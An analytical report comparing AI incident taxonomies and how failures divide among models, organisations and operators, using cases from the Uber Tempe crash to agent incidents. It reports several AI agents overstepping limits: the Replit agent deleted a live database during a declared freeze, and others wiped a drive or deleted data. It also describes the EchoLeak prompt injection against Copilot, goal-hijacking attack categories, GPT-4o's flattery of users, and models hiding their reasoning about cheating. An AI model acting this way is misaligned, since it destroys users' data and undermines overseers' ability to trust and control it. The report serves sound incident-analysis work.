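| Process and workflow | Too little time to react, too little power to intervene, unrealistic expectations | The first warning came 0.2 seconds before impact |
| Human–machine interface | Incomplete outputs, confusing displays, insufficient training | The set-up let the operator watch a video |
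| Human component | Automation bias, fatigue, lack of courage | The operator was not paying attention |
| Exogenous circumstances | Unreasonable laws, political pressure, poor safety culture | The law did not hold Uber accountable afterwards |

The categories separate the AI component, the workflow, the interface and the human, which none of the other schemes does. But they don't exactly match model, process and operator failure. "Human component" is wider than operator failure because it covers fatigue and stress whether or not the person could have done better. A radiologist's tiredness fits equally well under "fatigue" in the human category and "lack of rest" in the workflow category, and there is no rule for choosing between them.

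Process failures are also scattered across three categories. Insufficient training, for example, appears under the interface, while poor safety culture and insufficient resources are listed as exogenous, even though they arise inside the organisation. The last entry in the table, the law's treatment of Uber, cannot have helped to cause the crash because it happened afterwards.

Chiodo and colleagues based their categories on conversations with developers rather than on a sample of incidents. Between 2020 and 2022, one of them advised more than 25 AI start-ups on ethics and ran workshops with three other companies. The founders and engineers understood technical failures well but tended to treat everything else as the user's responsibility. Several made some version of the remark "This problem would be human error, and not a problem in our technology". Chiodo and colleagues then compared their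 observations with published research, including Reason's. This is reasonable evidence about what developers overlook, but it cannot show how often each kind of failure occurs.

Another case from Chiodo and colleagues shows how much a failure's classification can depend on the period a coder examines. In April 2025 two men allegedly carried firearms through an AI security scanner at the Melbourne Cricket Ground. Early accounts blamed human error in the manual check that was supposed to follow. It later emerged that the scanner had flagged both men but nobody had checked them with a metal-detecting wand. On that day's evidence, the guards failed to act on a correct alert. However, Chiodo and colleagues suggest that the scanner may have produced so many false alarms that the guards were tired and had stopped trusting it. If so, the scanner's errors about other visitors contributed to the failure,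 and a coder who looked only at its output for these two men would miss them.

Chiodo and colleagues also argue that each arrangement has typical weaknesses. A person who only monitors is prone to inattention and may hesitate to stop the machine. A person who makes one decision at the end depends on what the screen shows. In a long exchange, roles can become unclear and small biases can accumulate. A long exchange also leaves a fuller record of the questions and answers, but makes it harder to tell which of them led to the failure. These arguments are plausible, but Chiodo and colleagues did not measure failure rates under the three arrangements.

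### The organisation behind the system

Carl Macrae, a researcher at the University of Nottingham, analysed the same crash and found far more to record about Uber as an organisation. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, worked through 48 documents. Eighteen came from the US National Transportation Safety Board, which had investigated the crash, seven from Uber's safety reviews and company blog, and 23 from the press. He labelled each relevant fact, grouped the labels into patterns, and sorted the patterns into five sources of risk:

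- Structural sources lie in the way parts of the system depend on one another, so that a failure in one spreads to the next.
- Organisational sources include supervision, staffing, safety management and human factors.
- Technological sources are the limits and design features of the technology.
- Epistemic sources concern what people know, and fail to know, about the system.
- Cultural sources are shared values, beliefs and habits.

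According to the documents, Uber had no safety management system and no dedicated safety manager for its road tests. It could put new software on public roads before the software had passed a defined set of track tests. Five months before the crash, it cut the operators in each car from two to one. Volvo, which made the car, had fitted its own emergency braking, but this was disabled whenever Uber's system was driving.

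The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and kept reclassifying her as "vehicle", "bicycle" or "other". Each time, it discarded the record of her movement, which made her path harder to predict. It identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but then did nothing for one second because Uber had programmed a delay to prevent unnecessary hard braking after false alarms. The operator got no alert until the delay was over.

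That delay appears under three of the five sources. It is structural because it let a manageable problem grow, organisational because nobody had arranged to alert the operator to the hazard during the delay, and technological because the design traded safety for a smoother ride. Macrae intends the sources to overlap and describes each as a lens. Investigators who try all five may notice problems they would miss with only one. However, they cannot add up the results, because a single decision by Uber's engineers would count three times.

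The delay also shows the limits of a "machine" or "technological" label. People at Uber had programmed the software to wait, so the delay was a process failure by the developer. The changing classifications are better evidence of a model failure. Recognising pedestrians who crossed away from a marked crossing was within the software's intended use, because Uber was testing on public roads where its operators regularly encountered them. Uber's designers had not provided for these pedestrians, which was a further process failure.

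Macrae's scheme has no separate category for the operator. Records indicate that the Uber operator's phone was streaming a television show and that she was looking away from the road for about a third of the time the car was moving. Macrae accounts for this with two patterns: "vigilance dependencies", where a system's safety relies on constant human attention, and "supervisory degradation", where an organisation weakens its supervision of the system, as Uber did by removing the second operator. Both help to explain why Uber should have expected inattention, but neither lets an analyst record that an operator did less than her role reasonably required. A company that kept two operators, monitored their attention and trained them well could still employ someone who watched television, and an analyst using the scheme would have to describe that as an organisational weakness too.

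Macrae calls the framework provisional because it is based on a single crash. *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* (Macrae, 2024) later applied it to AI in healthcare and added patterns of resilience that may counter the risks.

### Technical causes

Few AI incidents receive a federal investigation, and entries in the AI Incident Database rest mostly on press reports. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) presents Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), a method designed for the database to infer technical causes from incomplete information.

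The annotator first records what the system was for, such as translation or face recognition, because this is nearly always clear from press reports. Next, the annotator checks which technologies were used in earlier incidents with the same goal, and combines this with expert knowledge to infer the technology in the new case. The annotator then consults the earlier incidents again to infer the technical cause, such as "concept drift", in which the data a system receives in use diverge from the data it was trained on. The annotator marks each label "known" if almost certain and "potential" if only probable, and attaches the relevant passage with a comment explaining the choice.

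The scheme's main strength is that it separates guesses from established facts. In their first trial, Pittaras and McGregor labelled 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time, and found an average of 3.78 technical causes for each. Slightly more than half of all their labels, including those for goals and technologies, were marked only as "potential".

Using earlier incidents as precedents can spread one annotator's guess to later labels. If the first annotator to consider a face-recognition failure guesses that the training data were too limited, the next annotator will find that guess when looking for precedents and may repeat it. Ten "potential" labels for the same cause could then all come from a single guess. The written comments help because readers can check whether an annotator had independent evidence.

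The scheme has since grown. In 2026 the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page listed "generalization failure" as the most frequent known technical failure, with 68 incidents, followed by "unsafe exposure or access" with 47 and "lack of transparency" with 42. Generalization failure usually means that a model performs badly on cases unlike those in its training data.

None of these labels can describe a process failure, and finer technical labels would not help. Each label describes a property of the AI system, whereas a process failure is something an organisation did or failed to do. Suppose two hospitals use the same scan model. One tests it on its own patients and keeps unflagged scans in order of arrival. The other skips the test and sends unflagged scans to the end of the queue. If the model misses the same kind of bleed at both, both incidents get the same technical label, although only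 the second hospital's procedures need correcting. "Unsafe exposure or access" comes closest, because somebody must have decided who could reach the system, but the label records only the unsafe access and not the decision that allowed it.

Readers can easily assume that an incident with four technical labels and no others had only technical causes. Pittaras and McGregor wrote that incidents usually have several kinds of cause, and they planned to add the perspectives of specialists in governance and human factors. The fields listed on the 2026 page still cover only goals, technologies and technical failures.

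Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, reached a partly technical scheme from a different direction. They objected that researchers and lawmakers debated whether AI systems were fair or explainable while taking for granted that they worked. To show how often this assumption fails, they took more than 800 cases from AIAAIC and kept 283, from 2012 to 2021, in which a technology sold as AI or data-driven had itself failed and caused harm. By tagging the cases repeatedly and merging the tags, they arrived at four groups:

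- Impossible tasks are those that no system could perform, either in principle or in practice.
- Engineering failures comprise faults of design, faults of implementation and missing safety features.
- Post-deployment failures comprise poor robustness, successful attacks and interactions that nobody anticipated.
- Communication failures occur when developers or vendors invent, exaggerate or misrepresent what a system can do.

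They excluded what they called infrastructural or environmental "meta" failures, in which the surroundings cause harm through the technology. That rule leaves out much of what this report calls process failure and almost all operator failure. The Melbourne scanner case would not qualify if the scanner correctly flagged both men, as the later reports suggest.

Two of the groups nevertheless trace failures to organisations. In 2020 researchers at Harrisburg University announced software that would supposedly detect criminality from a person's face. If appearance holds no information about criminality, better data and more training cannot help, so the mistake lies in deciding to build or buy such a system. That is a process failure, and so is a vendor's false claim about its product. The scheme therefore covers developers' process failures better than deployers'. Raji and colleagues mention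 that New York's transit authority continued its face recognition programme after a trial with a reported error rate of 100%. Their categories can describe the errors but not the decision to continue.

All of their cases predate ChatGPT, but the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reproduced the four groups in a discussion of general-purpose models. It added that many engineering and post-deployment failures may arise because people mismeasure or misunderstand what a model can do and deploy it on that basis. On this view, an organisation's poor testing often causes failures that look technical, and a coder who must assign each failure to one of the four groups would record only the technical part.

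### Human or AI

The MIT causal taxonomy has three variables, and a coder chooses one value for each. "Entity" is the main cause (AI, human or other), "intent" is whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal, and "timing" is whether the risk arose before or after deployment. According to the AI Incident Database, coders applied the scheme to 988 incidents, attributing 699 to AI, 281 to humans and 8 to neither.

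These choices are simple enough for a coder to make from a short news report. The problem is the value "human", whose definition gives three examples: choosing poor training data, designing a system maliciously and using a system improperly. The first is a process failure by the developer, and the last may be an operator failure. Organisations act only through people, so if "human" is the only alternative to "AI", a board that cancels safety tests goes into the same category as a user who presses the wrong button.

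Amazon's "user error" explanation of the Kiro outage has the same defect. Anyone who classified the outage on that basis would record its cause as "human", and later readers could not tell whether the engineer or the company's permissions had been at fault.

Coders placed 958 of the 988 incidents after deployment, so timing hardly separates developers' mistakes from operators', although developers do most of their work before release. Most harm occurs once people are using a system, even if a decision made years earlier caused it.

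The value "AI" can also include incidents with a human cause. Coders marked 416 incidents as intentional but attributed only 281 to humans and 8 to "other", so at least 127 incidents must be coded as both intentional and caused by AI. The scheme's example of an intentional risk is an AI system that somebody deliberately programmed to deceive. If a coder names AI as the main cause of such an incident, the entity field does not record the person who programmed the system.

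This is partly because the variables suit statements about risk better than they suit events. The definitions refer to how a risk "is presented" and illustrate difficult cases with sentences from the research literature. An author who writes that AI may deceive people has already chosen a main cause, so the coder only has to record it. For an incident, the coder has to choose the main cause, which for the missed scan would mean discarding at least one of the three causes.

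Agarwal and Nene offer more choices but run into a similar problem. Their taxonomy, designed for telecommunications, energy and other critical digital infrastructure, lists four causes:

- AI misconfiguration, such as wrong resource settings
- predictive maintenance error, such as a missed warning that equipment is about to fail
- security vulnerability
- human-related AI errors, for which the examples are "design flaws" and "oversight errors"

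The last item puts the designer and whoever was supervising in one category. "Oversight errors" could mean poor supervision or something that a person overlooked. Predictive maintenance is a task rather than a cause, and models fail at many other tasks for the same reasons. More surprisingly, "faulty AI decisions" are listed as an example of an incident type rather than as a cause.

The taxonomy covers cloud services, so the Kiro outage is a fair test of it. A coder could record the misconfigured permissions under AI misconfiguration or under human-related errors, and Kiro's decision to delete the environment under incident type. The cause field would then omit the agent's decision. Applying the taxonomy to a set of incidents might have exposed such overlaps, but Agarwal and Nene did not report doing so.

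### The schemes side by side

Analysts can convert a detailed scheme into a coarse one, but not the reverse. If a coder uses the five categories of Chiodo and colleagues, someone else can later combine workflow and human failures into MIT's "human" category, but nobody can separate the two in an entry coded only as "human". A database that may later be used to study process failures therefore needs to record them separately from the start, even if many entries remain blank or "potential".

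AI failure taxonomies don't agree on where integration failures belong. Chiodo and colleagues define the machine broadly enough to include the surrounding software, and their interface category covers only the user-facing side. Raji and colleagues would probably classify a faulty connection as an engineering failure. Taxonomies for AI agents use different categories again. For example, *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) derives 12 failure modes from 695 incidents.

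The table matches each scheme's categories to the definitions used here. The last column lists what a coder using that scheme could not record at all, or could not record separately.

| Scheme | Model failure | Process failure | Operator failure | No place for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiodo and colleagues | Machine components | Process and workflow, with parts of the interface and exogenous categories | Human component, if the person could reasonably have done more | None of the three, though process failures are scattered |
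| Macrae | Technological | Structural, organisational, epistemic and cultural, plus design decisions listed as technological | Only as part of organisational | Operator failure as a separate cause |
| GMF (Pittaras and McGregor) | Technical failure causes | None | None | Process and operator failures |
| Raji and colleagues | Engineering and post-deployment failures | Impossible tasks and communication failures | None | Operator failures and most process failures by deployers |
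| MIT causal taxonomy (AI Incident Database) | Entity: AI | Entity: human | Entity: human | The difference between process and operator, and any cause beyond the main one |
| Agarwal and Nene | Predictive maintenance error | AI misconfiguration, and design flaws under human-related AI errors | Oversight errors, under human-related AI errors | Model failures in tasks other than maintenance, except as an incident type |

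## Where do failures of AI agents fit?

Model, process and operator failure are easiest to tell apart when a model gives an output and a person decides what to do with it. The radiologist in the missed-scan example received a list and read the scans herself. An AI agent also acts on its output, so it takes over part of the operator's work, often with the operator's permissions, and the operator may learn what it did only afterwards.

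In 2024 Buck Shlegeris asked an agent to connect to his desktop computer, then walked away and forgot it was running. The agent made changes nobody had intended and left the computer unusable, a result Ezell and colleagues cite. Exceeding the request looks like a model failure, letting the agent run commands without approval looks like a process failure, and forgetting about the agent looks like an operator failure. In a hospital, different people would be responsible for each of these. Shlegeris had set up the process and was also the only operator, so asking who was responsible does not separate the causes.

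Agents can also act too fast for anyone to supervise. According to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, a Cursor coding agent deleted the production database of the company PocketOS, along with its backups, in roughly nine seconds. The agent used an access token that was meant for managing internet domains but also allowed it to delete live data. Nobody could have reviewed the deletion in that time, so the person who started the agent did not fail by letting it finish. The operator could only have failed earlier, by starting the agent with that token, and only if they could have known what the token allowed.

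Reason's active failures are committed by people at the controls, but an agent may run with nobody at the controls. Some researchers therefore treat the agent's own errors much as accident investigators treat a pilot's, while others examine what the people around the agent could have done.

### Causes in and around the agent

Ezell and colleagues took HFACS as one of their models, and they also work backwards from the event to earlier decisions. The last link in their chain is a "cognitive error" by the agent. They list four kinds and illustrate them with a coding agent that has to add payments to a website:

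- In an observation error, the agent overlooks a payment function that already exists and plans to write a duplicate.
- In an understanding error, it misses that a subscription means charging customers repeatedly.
- In a decision-making error, it builds its own form for card details when a safer ready-made one is available.
- In an action error, it chooses the right plan but writes code that doesn't handle errors.

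These labels describe visible flaws in what an agent does. Ezell and colleagues don't assume that an agent thinks as a person does.

System factors underlie the cognitive errors and stay the same wherever people use the agent. They are the training and feedback data, learning methods, scaffolding, and system prompt (instructions the developer adds to every use). A single system factor can cause a class of incidents. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively. OpenAI tentatively attributed the problem to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial.

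Contextual factors are specific to a particular deployment or task, and include unclear instructions, faulty or overly powerful tools, and missing or malicious information. For example, a customer-service agent that usually looks up a person's orders before giving advice might give generic advice whenever a limit on requests blocks the lookup.

The overlap that Ezell and colleagues acknowledge is clearest in an agent's reward function, which scores its behaviour during training. The function is part of the system, but it also encodes a goal from the task, so a developer could redesign the function or state the goal more clearly. Classifying faults by their remedy works well for repairing one agent, but it makes faults harder to count, because two analysts with different remedies available could put the same fault in different categories.

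The categories also don't match the division into model, process and operator failure, because system factors include both the trained model and its developer's later choices. In May 2025 someone changed the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, and Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Ezell and colleagues would classify the cause as a system factor, although the evidence points to a process failure at xAI and the trained model may have been following its instructions.

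Excessive tool access is a contextual factor whether the deployer granted it carelessly or the operator ignored a clear warning. Vague instructions are also contextual, even if the operator could easily have been precise. An analyst has to determine separately who should have acted differently.

The framework's main practical advantage is that it links each type of cause to the records that could confirm it or rule it out.

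| Records | Causes they help to test |
|---|---|
| System prompts, scaffolding logs, system documentation, records of changes | System factors |
| User prompts, web pages or emails the agent read, details of its tools and their errors | Contextual factors |
| The model's reasoning traces, its responses and actions, timestamps and similar data | All three, including cognitive errors |
| The exact version and settings, and access to the model | All three, mainly by re-running the incident |

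A reasoning trace is the text that many models write while working towards an answer. Without the records in the table's third row, an investigator could test for a cognitive error only by trying to reproduce the incident.

Without these records, part of a failure's cause can remain unknown, as happened with a security flaw called EchoLeak. Researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after they reported it. From public information, Ezell and colleagues identified a system factor (Copilot's scaffolding did not filter the harmful input or output) and a contextual factor (the email itself). They could not tell whether Copilot had mistaken the email's hidden instructions for the user's or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. These two errors might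 need different fixes, and distinguishing them would require internal logs.

Even complete logs may not show what caused a failure. Ezell and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. They also cite an experiment in which penalising models for reasoning about cheating led them to hide it. Logs may also be deleted or never stored. In 2025 Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and longer if they violated its rules. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for no storage.

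### What people can see, stop and undo

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Canwen Wang, Qing Xiao and two colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University asked what people could do when an agent failed. They searched 3,754 records in the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, checked 950 candidates against the original reports, and kept 695 incidents. Each involved a real agent, an actual failure or harm, and a breakdown between the agent and the people using or encountering it. They defined agents broadly, to include chatbots and image generators.

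Wang and colleagues sorted the incidents by level of autonomy. At low autonomy (453 incidents), the user takes part in every contribution the agent makes. At high autonomy (242 incidents), the agent leads the work, and the user delegates, approves or observes. The researchers derived the 12 failure modes from the incidents over more than 16 rounds of revision and grouped them into three stages.

| Stage | Failure mode | What goes wrong | Incidents | Of which high autonomy |
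|---|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear agent role | Users don't know that they are dealing with an AI, or what role it has | 88 | 25 |
| During interaction | Unclear provenance | Users can't tell where information came from or whether a person checked it | 224 | 40 |
| During interaction | Limited visibility | Users can't tell what the agent is doing, has done or plans to do | 38 | 19 |
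| During interaction | Insufficient control | Users can't easily pause, redirect or restrict the agent | 81 | 36 |
| During interaction | Boundary violation | The agent does more, or reaches further, than the user asked | 261 | 91 |
| When wrong | Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or other people | 152 | 38 |
| When wrong | No timely intervention | People can see the failure but have no real chance to stop it | 60 | 54 |
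| When wrong | Intervention or handoff failure | Someone tries to stop the agent or take over, but doesn't regain control | 42 | 17 |
| When wrong | No effective repair | The people affected can't undo the action or obtain a proper remedy | 42 | 20 |
| Over time | Accumulated behavioural drift | The agent gradually departs from its role or from what the user wants | 56 | 13 |
| Over time | Overextension of delegated authority | Permission given for one purpose spreads to others | 44 | 28 |
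| Over time | Unhealthy emotional and cognitive dependency | Users come to rely on the agent for support, judgement or tasks they used to manage | 54 | 5 |

The counts add up to 1,142, or about 1.6 per incident, because one incident can involve several modes. They describe what journalists and database editors recorded, and Wang and colleagues decline to infer from them how common each mode is in use.

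Every mode appeared at both levels of autonomy, but in different forms. Failures of repair, for example, usually concerned a system's statements at low autonomy and its actions at high autonomy. Microsoft's Copilot falsely described a German journalist as having committed crimes he had reported on, and the correction lasted only three days. Google's Antigravity agent deleted a user's entire drive partition while clearing one project's temporary files. Its command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed.

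High-autonomy failures can also affect people who never used the agent. One agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waitlist to see whether it could, and then could not restore that member's place.

Wang and colleagues conclude from such cases that what a person can know, see, stop and undo depends on how someone has configured the deployment, as well as on the model. In one of their examples, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31 and charged his card. If the same agent had only been able to report what it found, it would have given him a list.

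The reasoning is sound, because a model can misread a request under any configuration but can spend money only if someone has given it a means of payment. Still, the misreading and the payment access were both necessary for the purchase, just as all three causes were necessary for the missed scan. A model that understood "find" would have bought nothing even with the card available, so the reasoning doesn't show that the model mattered less.

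There is also no direct test of the claim. Wang and colleagues compared different products over a decade. They did not run one model on one task under several configurations, although they recommend that evaluators do so. Most of the high-autonomy cases came late in the decade, when agents were more capable, so some of the differences they attribute to autonomy may reflect newer technology or changes in what journalists reported.

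The method also partly explains the finding that all 12 modes occur at both levels. The modes came from a collection in which low-autonomy incidents outnumbered the others almost two to one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a collection mostly of autonomous agents might have produced different categories.

The modes don't translate directly into model, process and operator failure, because each describes a breakdown without specifying its cause. They are most useful for testing a claim of operator error. If people had no way to intervene in time, the person watching did not fail. Some failed interventions aren't operator failures either. A director of alignment research at Meta saw an agent start to delete her email and repeatedly told it to stop from her phone. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process, more than 200 messages were gone. She had supervised the agent adequately,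 but the stop command did not work.

An undetected failure is more ambiguous. The consultancy Deloitte delivered a report to an Australian government department containing invented academic references and an invented quotation from a court judgment. An academic outside the firm found them after publication. Unlike the owner of a rapidly emptying inbox, Deloitte's staff had a real opportunity to catch the error by checking the references before publication. The failure mode alone does not establish whether one person skipped a required check (an operator failure) or Deloitte required none (a process failure).

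### Failures between agents, and attacks on them

Some systems divide a task among several agents, for instance with one writing code and another testing it. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined seven popular frameworks on more than 200 tasks. Their taxonomy, MAST, has 14 failure modes in three groups: poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of the result. They developed it from 150 traces, or step-by-step records of what the agents did, and the conference version of the paper applies it to more than 1,600.

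MAST attributes failure mainly to how designers organise the agents, and less to the underlying model. If the developer assigned no agent to check the result, that is a process failure, even if every agent did its part correctly. MAST covers coordination among agents but not with people, so it has no category for an operator who accepted a bad result or a company that deployed the system carelessly.

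MAST also misses many faults that arise in building and maintaining such systems. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compares MAST with a newer taxonomy of 65 types, based partly on failures that developers reported on the code-sharing site GitHub. About 63% of the GitHub cases fell into types with no MAST equivalent. The researchers also inspected 50 cases individually and judged that MAST could not express 39. Each of the 14 MAST modes matched at least one of the new types, although MAST draws finer distinctions about coordination. The comparison shows which failures each scheme can describe, but not whether either gives better diagnoses.

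Failures are also harder to classify when agents act for different people, because the same act can faithfully serve one and be a failure for another. In MAST's systems, the agents share a workspace and a common task. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) considers agents that keep their information private and answer to separate principals, meaning the people or organisations they act for. If a seller's agent tells a buyer's agent the lowest price its owner would accept, it helps the buyer but fails the seller. An incident record would therefore have to state whose instructions the agent was meant to follow before its action could be classified as a model failure. Wang and colleagues found no incident in which agents represented parties with conflicting interests, and they expect that such cases might require a new mode.

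Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) describes a scheme that classifies failures by their effects. The company's AI red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, based the scheme on its own tests, input from other Microsoft teams and interviews with outside practitioners. In a security failure, the agent loses confidentiality, availability or integrity, for example because an attacker alters its purpose. A safety failure harms users or society, for example when the agent gives some users worse service than others. The scheme also separates failures unique to agents from older ones, such as bias, that become more likely or more serious in agents.

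Neither distinction identifies who or what was at fault. An attacker may succeed because the model obeys malicious text, because the deployer granted too much access, or because the operator approved a suspicious request, and all three would be security failures. The scheme is meant to help engineers anticipate problems, which doesn't require assigning fault.

After a year of further tests, Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added seven categories:

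- compromised plugins, tools and other supplies
- hijacking of the agent's goal
- false claims of identity or permission between agents
- misleading visual content aimed at agents that operate a screen
- contamination of a session by material introduced earlier
- abuse of the protocols that connect agents to tools
- disclosure of the agent's internal design

Microsoft warned that testing the model alone will not reveal some of these failures, including false claims between agents and contamination of a session. Testers have to run the complete system through whole tasks. A model could therefore pass all its developer's tests and still fail once connected to other agents. That would be an integration failure if the connection was faulty, or a process failure if nobody had tested the connection.

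### Replit's deletion of a production database

In July 2025 a company founder was using a coding agent made by Replit, an online programming platform. The founder had declared a freeze on code and actions and had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing. The agent still ran commands that deleted the company's live production database. Replit's chief executive apologised.

The agent then wrote, "I deleted the entire database without permission during an active code and action freeze". This message agrees with the founder's account of what happened, but it is poor evidence of why it happened. A language model can write a fluent admission whatever led to the action. If reasoning written before an action can be unreliable, an explanation written afterwards deserves at least as much caution.

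The case for a model failure is strong, because a coding agent's job includes obeying an instruction not to act. But it assumes the instruction reached the model. If the scaffolding had dropped the freeze from a long conversation, the fault would be an integration failure, and the scaffolding logs would show it. If a tool had wrongly identified the live database as a test copy, the fault would be in the tool, and its responses would show the error. The agent's message mentions the freeze, which suggests the model still had the instruction, unless the founder had repeated it after the deletion.

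Whichever explanation is right, the agent could delete the database only because it was able to run destructive commands on it. The freeze was an instruction, and nothing in the system enforced it. Wang and colleagues argue that an agent weighs a typed prohibition against its other instructions, whereas a real barrier would stop it. Giving the agent access to live data was therefore also a process failure, but it is harder to say whose. Replit designed a product in which an agent could ignore a freeze. The founder acted as a deployer by choosing to use it with real data, and was also the operator. How much the founder contributed to the failure depends on what Replit had told customers about the limits of a freeze.

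Operator failure is the least supported classification, because the founder gave the right instruction more than once and learned of the deletion only after it was complete.

The table applies each scheme to the deletion. Wang and colleagues coded the case themselves, and the other entries apply the schemes' definitions.

| Scheme | How it would record the deletion | What the entry would leave out |
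|---|---|---|
| Ezell and colleagues | A decision-making error by the agent, with excessive tool access as a contextual factor | Whether Replit or the founder should have limited the access |
| Wang and colleagues | Insufficient control | Why the agent did not obey the freeze |
| MAST (Cemri and colleagues) | Disobeying the task specification, if an analyst applies the scheme to a single agent | The agent's access to live data, and the founder's role |
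| Microsoft | A safety failure (harm to a user) or a security failure (loss of data) | The cause |

Ezell and colleagues would give Replit the most guidance on what to investigate. Wang and colleagues' entry is most useful to other customers, who can't inspect the model but can ask whether a code freeze is enforceable. In the AWS outage, too, an agent with an engineer's permissions destroyed part of a live system, but the missing safeguard was a second person's approval.

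## When is "operator error" the right label?

Companies, investigators and reporters often blame operator error because the last action of the person at the controls is easy to identify. Automation researchers argue that this label is often wrong because designers and managers had left the operator no realistic chance to prevent the harm. But operators do sometimes neglect clear duties they could have carried out, so investigators need a way to determine whether the operator could realistically have done what the job required.

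### How blame reaches the operator

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator rather than eliminate them. According to *The ironies of human factors* (2025), her first irony was that the operator's contribution becomes more crucial as the control system becomes more advanced. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves the operator with the tasks the designers could not automate, which are usually rare and difficult.

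When a system seldom fails, its operator's attention drops. A failure then leaves little time to take over, and the operator takes the blame as the person nearest the event.

Suppose the hospital's scan model makes a mistake on one scan in 500, and the radiologist reads 50 scans a day. She will come across a mistake about once every ten working days. On the other 499 scans, checking the model's result takes time and changes nothing.

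People are poor at this kind of watching. In a passage reproduced in *Ironies of automation* (2020), Bainbridge cited experiments from 1950 to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something that rarely changes. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring, and then asked who would notice if the alarm failed. Better automation can make the problem worse. Research reviewed in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that people detect failures less well in systems that seldom fail. (NTSB stands for the National Transportation Safety Board.)

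When the automation does fail, it can hand over control at a very difficult moment. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up when he needed to push it down. The nose rose so far that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbus aircraft, where pilots monitor more than they steer, so they had little practice flying by hand.

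The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a person with limited control takes the blame for a crash. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver. Formal rules can help to create a moral crumple zone. Under the certification standards that Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. American regulations also make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. If a handover meets the standard but goes badly, only the pilot can officially have failed.

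Press coverage can have the same effect. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of how much cooling water remained, so the operators inferred the level from another tank, which stayed full. They shut off the backup pumps because they thought there was too much water. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline attributing the accident primarily to human error.

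Elish acknowledges that the operators' actions made the accident worse and that automation has made flying much safer overall. Her argument is about how people assign blame afterwards. She chose her cases to illustrate that argument, so they can't show how often people assign blame this way.

In one of Elish's cases, however, the press blamed the computer rather than the technicians. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had not delivered the dose. Elish points out that these accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. If she is right, people should be most sceptical of "operator error" in the first days after an accident, when they know what the operator did but don't yet know the machine's design history.

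### People checking AI output

Automation bias can mislead even an operator who is looking at a wrong output, and paying more attention is not enough to prevent it. MITRE's *Five AI Fails (and How We Can Learn From Them)* (2021) traces overtrust in AI to people's tendency to assume that automation is perfect, defer to apparent experts, and take mental shortcuts when information is complex.

MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government, cites an experiment in which a robot was supposed to guide 42 people to an exit during a staged fire emergency. The robot passed obvious exits and got lost, but 37 of the 42 kept following it. Because these people were neither trained nor required to supervise robots, the result is weak evidence of how a professional whose job is to check would behave.

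A 2025 trial in Pakistan by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues comes closer. They gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose, along with recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors received error-free recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases. The first group averaged about 85% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 73% for the second. All the doctors had completed a course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically.

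The trial was small, and no real patient was at risk. Half of the cases contained errors, far more than a doctor would normally meet, which could have made the doctors more suspicious than usual. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the course helped. It does show that trained professionals can still be misled by wrong advice, so an investigator shouldn't infer carelessness just because an expert accepted a wrong output.

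### The Tempe crash

The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in March 2018 tests both sides of the argument, because Uber's records show almost second by second what the software and the operator were doing. The table combines the software log with the video of the operator, both from the NTSB.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | No detection yet | Looks down towards her phone |
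| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle", and predicts that she will stay out of the car's path | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Finds an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
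| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and starts a one-second delay in braking | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

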